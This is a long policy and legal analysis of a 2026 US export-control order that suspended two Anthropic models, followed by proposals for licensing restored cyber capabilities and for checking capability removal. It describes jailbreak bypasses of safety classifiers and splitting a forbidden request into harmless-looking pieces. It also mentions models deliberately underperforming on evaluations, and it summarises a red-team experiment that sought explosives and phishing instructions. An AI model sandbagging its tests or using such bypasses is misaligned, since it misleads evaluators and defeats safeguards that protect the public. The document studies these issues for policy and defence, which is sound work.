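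The two sides also disagreed about how good a safeguard has to be. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the government. Someone who sees the underlying model as a weapon would treat even a minor bypass as a warning. Anthropic replied that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that any narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

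The best case for the government, given by Loveless (2026) in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials who fear that foreigners are getting a dangerous capability should stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. That is reasonable for the first few days, when nobody can be sure how far a bypass reaches. It is less convincing as a reason to keep the controls for 18 days, since testers could run the same requests through other models in an afternoon.

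### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company could supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies, government agencies and other institutions named in an annex to his letter. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. This solved the problem of checking users' nationality, because Anthropic now had to check only their organisation.

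The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for several days selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the one Anthropic had made safe for the public.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of defenders | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 named US organisations | No customers |
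| 1 July | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public |

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained the additional classifier described earlier, which blocks Amazon's technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear what the order was meant to correct, unless officials thought a model this capable needed even stronger ones.

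The government attached conditions when it lifted the licence requirement. According to TechCentral, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also offered computing power for government tests and expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The terms thus gave officials a say over future models as well as the two covered by the order.

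### The power Lutnick used

The Export Administration Regulations restrict what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that particular exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

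Early accounts disagreed about the legal basis for the order because the government had not published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed to BIS's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The legal basis became clear once Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both identify it as section 744.22 of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which comes from the 2018 Act.

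Section 744.22, which restricts exports that could help foreign military intelligence, lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in listed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition of such a use is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military equipment in support of an intelligence service. Lutnick did not explain which use of this kind Fable or Mythos would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but says it is unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide ban that covers every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

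Under the same section, BIS must review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Lutnick's letter invited Anthropic to apply for licences, but the company could expect BIS to refuse them and would need to negotiate instead.

The other provision, Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, fits better in one respect. It tells the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and it lists informing a person that a licence is required as one acceptable interim measure. But it applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process that involves several departments and includes a public comment period. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

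### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even a letter that followed every procedure could restrict only exports and similar transfers. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on a server that Anthropic or a partner controls, and only text crosses the border. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. That rule still doesn't settle whether answering someone's prompts releases the technology behind the answers.

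Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on any use of the running model. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and anyone who has them can run a copy. But controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers and hardly any customers. Outputs are a harder case. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working exploit might qualify if hacking software is such an item. Lutnick, however, named the models without specifying any outputs or the controlled items they would help with.

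He was therefore relying on the broadest reading, that any use of the model by a foreigner is a transfer, which is also the hardest to defend. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

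Commerce's most promising reply is that a rival laboratory could gradually acquire the capability through distillation, by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The regulations exclude finished programs, the form a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release.

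The comparison is good, but a court might still treat the two differently if it decided that copying a model's abilities by questioning it is now much more practical than reverse-engineering a large program. Sanctions law also shows that Congress can let the government control online services when it wants to. The Treasury already forbids supplying certain cloud services to Russia, though under a different statute with different definitions.

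A withdrawal order could also conflict with free speech protections. The sanctions statute protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from government control. The Secretary cannot use section 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, against these materials either, although the Harvard essay treats the protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. No court has decided whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

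Commerce probably had the power to control Fable's weights, and might have been able to control specific dangerous outputs if it had named them. Its claim to control every conversation with a foreigner was much weaker.

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. The members also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. An established licensing system would have settled such questions before it was used.

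Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of them at a hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. That may well be correct for letters in general, but it does not address the separate process in section 4817, in which several departments first have to identify the technology that needs controlling.

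Kessler also denied that the order had resulted from a phone call, saying it was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extremely strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI was worried about the model's abilities but impressed by its safeguards. The public can't check this without seeing the evaluation.

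Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, but he expected the government to write further rules on releasing frontier models.

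### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of hacking ability and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would decide which models qualified. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and supply the model first to trusted partners chosen with the government.

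The order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or advance clearance of new models. Lutnick did not strictly contradict this, because he relied on an older statute and the disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises. But the tests and the threshold did not yet exist when he wrote to Anthropic, so there was no agreed standard for the company to meet.

OpenAI was affected next. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. O'Brien reports that only customers with the administration's approval could use it. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) describes a government-curated access list that went beyond the voluntary scheme of 2 June. OpenAI considered Sol better at finding and fixing flaws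 than at carrying out attacks, and judged it to be below the company's risk threshold.

OpenAI complied but objected, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that appointees were choosing who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Sol became generally available in July, after CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

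Because OpenAI acted on a request, its customers had no order to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic's could at least sue over a letter. Informal requests are quicker and less disruptive than export controls, and Sol's roughly 20 early customers were better off than Fable's users, who had no access. But outsiders can't easily tell how much choice a company has. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. A person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the letter created a "de-facto licensing regime", since no company would want to cross the White House.

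The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the export order was meant to punish Anthropic, because it meant that by the end of June the government was restricting a competitor's model too, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Some commentators had seen the order as further punishment because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any link.

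### What the courts have decided

Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case in early July, days after the controls ended (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). So the government withdrew two models and restored them on its own terms without ever having to defend its reading of the law. It could send another such letter, and the dispute might again end before a court had time to rule.

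Two later rulings in the Pentagon dispute give only indirect guidance, because neither was about exports or what the public may use. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the company's designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security grounds for excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The rulings suggest that a challenge to a future export order could go either way, depending on how far the judges defer to the government on national security.

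### Would an order about one capability have been enough?

Lutnick's order took away everything Fable could do, including drafting contracts and summarising reports, because of what it might do with software vulnerabilities. A narrower order would have covered only its hacking skills. Mayer Brown thinks the government may really have wanted to control only those skills, and suggests that BIS could identify the technical measures of a model's abilities that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know in advance which capabilities needed a licence.

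A clear definition of the capability would not have been enough to keep Fable running on 12 June. Fable's classifiers were already supposed to block dangerous cyber requests, and the government complained that someone had got past them. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to withhold only exploit-writing from foreigners, the two sides would still have argued about whether the block was good enough. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for getting it wrong, so it might have switched the model off anyway.

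Anthropic could perhaps have used a much cruder block. At the time, it already sent nearly all biology requests to a weaker model, and it could have done the same with every request involving computer code until the new classifier was ready. A classifier built to detect attacks could miss Amazon's technique because the technique looked like ordinary code repair, but code is easier to recognise than an attack. Programmers, who are some of Fable's most important users, would have lost it for two weeks, but Legion's customers could have kept drafting documents with it.

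Removing a capability would be more dependable than blocking it. A version of Fable with its hacking skills in a separate module, as in the GRAM experiments, might have stayed online with that module deleted. But no company had deployed such a model, and exploit-writing is hard to isolate in a module because it is so closely tied to general programming. A narrow order might work better in future if a government's concern were virology.

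Even the best order to withdraw a capability would not have addressed the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. The problem there was who the customers were, and the remedy is to vet customers better or expel the customer concerned.

The practical obstacle in June was time, because Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and test the classifier that satisfied the government, and officials had given it 90 minutes. A narrow order can work that quickly only if the developer already has a reduced version of the model, which the government has tested and accepts, to switch to while the two sides argue about the rest. As Levi and colleagues describe it, the June executive order provides for early testing of new models but not for such a fallback.

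## What would a licence to restore a capability require?

In June 2026 Anthropic had to negotiate with officials over who could use its models, because no law set the terms. A licence, meaning permission from a public authority, would set them in advance. In its letter, the Commerce Department invited only Anthropic to apply for licences, so a hospital or a bank had no way to obtain the capability. President Trump's June executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a fuller scheme would probably need an act of Congress.

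### Four possible licence holders

A government could license the developer, each release of a model, the user who gets a capability back, or the body that vets users.

Licensing the developer would resemble chartering banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need congressional approval to operate. Smaller companies would get charters from a new federal authority, and all charters would need reapproval after ten years. Such a charter would govern who may train and keep a full model, with all its dangerous capabilities. It would do little to determine whether a particular tester should regain access to exploit-writing. A regulator would be unlikely to close a company over one badly chosen customer, and ten years is a long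 time between reviews when a single new model can be much more capable than the last.

Licensing each release is an older idea. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first international AI safety summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. A release licence could keep a model off the market, or allow it out only with certain capabilities blocked. But after release, a developer can restore a capability in the same weights by changing a setting. If every such change needs a licence, the authority has to rule on a stream of account settings, but if no change needs one, a company could release a model with exploit-writing blocked and restore that capability the next day to anyone it likes.

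A user's licence specifies who gets the restored capability and for what purpose. It does not affect what developers build or keep for their own use. It also cannot cover open-weight models unless the government makes it an offence to run downloaded software without permission, which would be very hard to enforce.

The remaining option is to license the vetting body and let it decide which users to approve. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers a possible template. The bill would license independent verification organisations to assess how well developers control catastrophic risks. An applicant would have to disclose its funding, show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It would lose the licence if it departed seriously from the plan, if technology made its methods obsolete, or, with some exceptions, if models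 it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The same terms would suit a body that vets users, which would lose its licence if it kept approving criminals. Such a body could also make one decision for the whole industry, which would have helped the security researcher whom Anthropic approved instantly and OpenAI rejected without giving a reason.

None of these licences obliges a company to supply anything. A driving licence doesn't make anyone sell its holder a car, and OpenAI could still turn down a hospital that had a licence for exploit-writing. If lawmakers want a licence to guarantee access, they have to require the developer to restore the capability for licence holders. A weaker rule would only require the developer to give reasons for refusing.

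### Credentials matched to answers

Wybitul describes how access controls could determine which users may get which answers. The developer would sort sensitive material into categories by field and risk, with help from experts, and set a check for each category. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

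As the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns the answer to a category and the system looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and tells them which one they need. If the classifier has low confidence in the category, the system can log the answer and send it for review before the user sees it.

Refusing doubtful requests by default helps against an attacker who breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces. Today a model may refuse to explain how to make a virus evade the immune system but answer a series of ordinary questions that together provide the same information. Under Wybitul's scheme, the attacker would need a real credential to get those answers.

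Sorting capabilities by how often they serve harmful ends is the hard part. Wybitul suggests dividing work with a dangerous pathogen into components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it and operating the special equipment. Experts would then judge each component. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons, as evidence that such a breakdown is sometimes possible. He concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that legitimate work also needs.

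He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. He estimates from Anthropic's usage data that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. That figure is an average across all users, and a virologist would face the check far more often.

One of Wybitul's proposals for building the classifier uses the model's own structure. If virology knowledge sits in a separate module, the system can check the user's credentials whenever that module becomes active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. In 2025 Wybitul called this entirely theoretical. The GRAM experiments have since shown that a developer can confine knowledge of a subject to a module in fairly small models, but in those experiments the developer switches the module on or off, and the model does not activate it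 by itself.

The scheme fits biology better than computer security. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has permission to handle dangerous material, and that permission changes slowly. Penetration testers need the consent of each new target's owner, even when they hold a certificate that shows their skill. A licence for exploit-writing therefore needs a list of permitted targets, which Wybitul's categories of output don't include.

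### Starting from the defender

Another approach, differential access, starts by identifying which defenders matter most and aims to give them a lasting advantage over attackers. It therefore treats withholding a capability from defenders as a danger too, because attackers may steal a similar capability, build it, or find it in an open model while the defenders go without.

The developer first assesses how much the model can do in attack and defence. It then judges each defender's maturity (the ability to use the capability securely) and criticality (how much depends on that defender). For low-risk capabilities, the developer promotes access widely, with incentives if necessary. For medium-risk ones, it manages access with identity checks and controls on what each user can do. For the most dangerous ones, it denies access by default and makes a few exceptions.

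Lives depend on a hospital, but it may have only a handful of security staff, so it does badly on this scale. Defenders normally have to be more mature to get access to more capable models. Differential access also allows conditional extension, which lets a less mature defender have the capability if added controls make up for the weakness. The hospital's staff might work in the developer's supervised environment or use a reduced tool derived from the full model.

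In the most restrictive version, a government or other operator keeps the model, attacks the hospital's network at the hospital's request and reports the weaknesses it finds. The hospital never gets access to the capability, so only the operator would need a licence. This would suit a hospital with no testers of its own, but the hospital would have to wait its turn and let an outside body attack its systems.

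As a basis for public licences, differential access would be harder to defend in court than Wybitul's scheme. A company can reasonably favour the applicant whose work protects more people, and OpenAI already uses similar criteria. But a licence ordinarily goes to anyone who meets the conditions, so a public authority would struggle to justify turning down an honest and competent applicant for protecting too few people. Differential access seems better suited to deciding who gets a new capability first, with credentials determining who is eligible.

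### How the United States licenses work with dangerous pathogens

Both proposals leave the decisions largely to developers. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, the government makes comparable decisions about several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. The health and agriculture departments run the program jointly.

A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers anything on the list. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers only the agents, activities and rooms it names. The laboratory must write security, safety and emergency plans and appoint a responsible official, who answers for compliance. It needs advance authorisation to send a listed agent to another laboratory, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

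Even at a registered laboratory, each person who will have access must first pass an FBI check for legal bars, such as conviction for a serious crime. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before they have access and keep watching for problems afterwards.

Federal inspectors can arrive without warning. The government can suspend or revoke a registration and impose large fines. A person who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. A laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal in writing.

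Congress greatly strengthened these rules in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people. The Justice Department later concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory, who had authorised access to the bacteria, sent them. Personal checks make such a case less likely, but they rely on a person's record, so a licensed user with a clean record could still misuse an AI capability.

Several features of the programme would carry over well. It licenses the organisation and clears each individual separately, so a laboratory can't give new staff access until they have been cleared. It also ties permission to a particular activity in a particular place.

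The comparison fails on copying, because a model's weights are easier to copy than microbes. Growing microbes takes a laboratory and some skill, whereas a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original on suitable computers. What the model produces can spread even more easily. A working exploit may be a short text file, and once the tester has it, the licence no longer controls where it goes.

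No inspector can visit every office from which people send requests to a hosted model, but the developer can record each request and end a user's access within seconds. A public authority could therefore in principle supervise the use of a hosted model more closely than work in a pathogen laboratory, where nobody can record every use of a stored sample or cut off access to it that quickly.

No American laboratory can lawfully avoid the programme by getting anthrax elsewhere, but a tester refused a licence for a restricted cyber capability could wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up, then download it legally. Within months, a licence requirement that once made sense might only burden honest users, so it needs a way to lapse.

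### What the proposed laws would reach

The US Congress has three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what a developer would need before releasing a model.

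Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills with a full licensing scheme. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and would require models to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

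None of the three, as their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, would license individual users, but they might still affect restoration indirectly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Offering exploit-writing to a new class of customers could well qualify, though approving one more hospital almost certainly would not. Even where the definition applied, the developer would have to publish a report on the modified model but would not need to wait for permission.

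| Law or proposal | What it requires of a model | Effect on one user's access |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reports and outside assessment | None; restoring a capability to a large group might require a new report |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None directly; an approval could perhaps carry conditions on who may use the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and standards | None directly; standards could perhaps cover vetting |
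| American AI Security Act | Review by the National Security Agency before release or after a substantial modification | None directly; a large restoration might trigger a review |
| EU AI Act | Duties on developers, with a power to restrict or withdraw a model | Could take access away; cannot grant it |

The FRONTIER Act contains useful rules for taking a capability away. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which covers the July version of the Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at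 a hearing if the developer asked for one.

Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would make such orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence use, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground and send another letter.

A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive comes closest to giving users a right of access. It would require AI firms to give the developers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix vulnerabilities. Because the duty would fall on the company, the maintainer of a widely used free program would not have to persuade anyone that the work was important enough.

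Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can already request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

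The AI Office could presumably ask a company to limit a capability to vetted users, but it has no procedure for a hospital in Lyon that wants the capability back. The hospital's one indirect route is through the company's own commitments. If the company responds to the AI Office's request by offering commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. These could include vetting users by published criteria and hearing their appeals.

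These gaps all arise from regulating models by the amount of computing used to train them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys such regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to the model's use. For example, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but changing one customer's settings involves no training.

### A specimen licence

Suppose a regional hospital with two security testers wants to use a model to check whether its repairs to known software flaws have worked. No authority issues licences to restore a capability today, so the terms below are an illustration, and the time periods in them are guesses at what would be workable.

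| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | The hospital, acting through two named testers who have passed identity and background checks. They may not share their access. |
| Capability | Writing and running exploits for publicly known flaws, to test repairs. The licence excludes self-spreading code, destruction of data and attempts to evade detection. |
| Model version | One named model in one named configuration. A new version needs an amendment unless tests show no significant gain in exploit-writing. |
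| Permitted targets | Listed systems that the hospital owns, and practice copies of them. Suppliers' systems need the supplier's written consent. Equipment connected to patients is off limits. |
| Term | Twelve months, or until the authority finds that unrestricted models match the capability. |
| Logging | The developer keeps requests, answers and network connections for twelve months, and strips out patient data. |
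| Revocation | The developer may suspend access at once, for up to 72 hours. The authority may suspend it for up to 45 days or revoke it, with written reasons and, for a suspension, the conditions for lifting it. |
| Appeal | A hearing within ten working days, before someone who took no part in the decision. The authority has to justify its action, and the hospital can then go to court. |

The list of targets is the licence's most important clause and the hardest to enforce. The developer could route all the model's network traffic through a gateway that connects only to the listed addresses. This would stop the model from attacking anyone else, but a tester could still copy the exploit and run it from a laptop at home against another hospital that hadn't installed the patch.

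A stricter design would keep the exploit inside the gateway. The model would write it, run it against the hospital's server and report whether it succeeded, without showing the tester the code. That result is most of what the hospital needs to check a repair, and the gateway could repeat the test after the next update. But the tester couldn't inspect the exploit before it ran, and a badly written exploit could crash the server that schedules operations. The licence could therefore allow the code to be released only for tests on practice copies of the network, or it could allow hidden exploits to run only on those copies, although they never quite match the real network.

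Software agents complicate the holder clause. Ansari points out that identity checks on model use have to handle large numbers of program-generated requests. The two testers may set up an agent that runs overnight and sends thousands of requests under one tester's name. The licence should make that tester answerable for the requests and cap their number, to limit what a thief who takes over the account could do overnight.

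The model clause is there because developers replace their products quickly. OpenAI's main general model was GPT‑5.5 in May, and the company had reached GPT‑6.2 by the end of November. If each new version required a new application, the hospital would spend much of the year waiting. An amendment based on test results is quicker, but someone other than the developer should confirm the results, because the developer wants its customers to upgrade.

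### Would the licence arrive too late?

Delay is a serious objection because restriction only helps temporarily. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a House bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Closed models have led open ones by four to seven months, so a two-month review would take up roughly 30% to 50% of that lead. If each user then waited another two months for a licence, defenders could lose the entire lead at the lower estimate.

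The authority can do many of its checks before the model exists. The hospital's ownership of its network and the testers' backgrounds don't depend on which model they use, so it could check them in advance and issue the licence when the developer's test results arrive. A hospital under attack could get a licence for a few days based on an existing registration.

The American AI Security Act lets a developer go ahead with a release if the government misses its deadline. This puts pressure on officials, but the same rule would be riskier for user licences. There are few frontier developers and they are well known, whereas criminals could file thousands of false applications for user licences and hope that some ran past the deadline. Automatic approval would be safer for renewals, where the authority already knows the holder.

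All of this depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for government assessment is effective only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can keep up with releases. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. User licences would involve far more applicants. Google's cyber programme alone had more than 650 partners in September, so a single federal office would probably have to delegate most of the vetting to licensed bodies and check samples of their work.

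### Small applicants

Besides an identity check, the hospital would have to pay for background checks, secure logins, a list of its systems and someone to keep the records. Suppose these requirements cost any licence holder an illustrative $20,000 a year. A security firm that ran 200 tests a year would pay $100 per test, while a two-person firm that ran ten would pay $2,000. Fixed costs like these are one reason people fear that licensing entrenches large companies.

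A regional association could hold one licence covering all its member hospitals and employ the testers, with each hospital's systems on the list of targets. This would lower the cost per hospital, but one stolen login would then expose many networks, so the association would need stronger security than any member had before.

The authority could also vary the requirements with the danger. A volunteer who maintains free software mostly needs to find and fix flaws in one program. The licence could permit work on that program only, using a copy in a sealed practice environment. This would leave little opportunity for harm, so an identity check and proof that the volunteer maintains the program might be enough.

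Public money could also help pay for licensing. The House bill on open-source access would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency award grants to critical open-source developers based in the United States. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to verification bodies and large developers, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A similar fee could pay for user licences. The companies profit from selling the restricted capability, so it is reasonable to ask them to pay for vetting a hospital that can't afford it.

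### Applicants abroad

A foreign hospital may be unable to produce the documents an American authority knows how to check. Wybitul recognises that requiring credentials unavailable in some countries could exclude legitimate researchers. He proposes that developers work with regional authorities and review applications by hand until a better route exists. Manual review is slow, but it would let a qualified applicant in Kenya present other evidence.

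A licence could admit some foreigners, as the pathogen programme does. That programme bars most nationals of countries that the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism, with an exception for permanent residents, but other foreigners who pass the FBI's check can work with listed agents. Lutnick's June letter did not distinguish between countries.

For users outside the United States, governments could recognise each other's licences. A British authority would vet a British hospital, and an American developer would accept the result. Ansari observes that international agreements can create shared certification authorities, which no country could build alone. The weakness is that a government could vouch for its own spies. An intelligence service could set up a convincing security firm, and its home authority would have no reason to expose it.

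Keeping the model on the developer's servers limits the damage. An American authority could not easily fine or inspect the foreign firm, but the developer could cut it off as soon as it saw an attack on an unlisted target in the logs. The developer loses that control if the licence lets a foreign partner run the weights itself. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on the use of models, and finds none adequate against a capable state that controls the deployment. A licence for use abroad should therefore allow only hosted access.

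A simpler rule that refused every foreign applicant would send some of them to models that nobody supervises. A hospital in Nairobi that can't get a licence can download the open-weight model GLM‑5.3 and use it to test its own network without a list of targets or a log.

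## How can an outsider check what has been removed and restored?

A licence to restore a capability for one hospital makes sense only if the developer withholds that capability from everyone else. An outsider therefore has to check whether the public version of the model lacks the capability, and whether only authorised users can switch it back on. Testing the model can help with the first check. The second mostly requires records, because a restored model works just as well for a criminal approved by mistake as for a vetted hospital.

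### Why a failed test does not prove absence

A model that writes a working exploit during a test has that capability. A model that fails may lack it, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Researchers use the word elicitation for the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools or extra training. However much effort the tester makes,

best result in the test ≤ the most the model can do

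so a test gives only a lower bound. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, call the shortfall the elicitation gap. Someone with a better harness, more computing power or different ideas may get more out of a model than its developer did. Models can also deliberately underperform on the tests meant to measure them.

Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, which reports that the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of the same 89 tasks, depending only on the harness. A tester using the worst harness would have seen the model pass only about a quarter as many tasks as with the best one.

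Repeating a test reduces uncertainty only about attempts of the same kind. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so after 300 straight failures a tester can be fairly confident that the success rate is under 1%. An attacker who sent 10,000 such requests might still succeed about 100 times, and the calculation does not apply to an attacker who finds a better method.

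A tester who can only send requests to a model can check whether the developer has blocked a capability, but not whether the developer has removed it, as the Korean experiment described earlier showed. To check removal, the tester has to retrain the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to hand over the weights or let the tester train a copy on the developer's servers.

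### When the grader is wrong

Large tests produce more answers than people can easily read, so testers often have another AI model grade them. Riegler and colleagues show how misleading these grades can be. In January 2026 they used five copies of a small model (1.2 billion parameters) to attack GPT‑4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Over 15 rounds, the copies prompted their targets for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer, building on whatever had worked in earlier rounds. The two targets graded each other's answers. One researcher then read every answer graded as a success and kept only those that gave specific, usable means of causing harm.

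| | GPT‑4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 225 | 225 |
| Successes according to the AI grader | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Usable harmful content according to the human reader | 103 (45.8%) | 0 |

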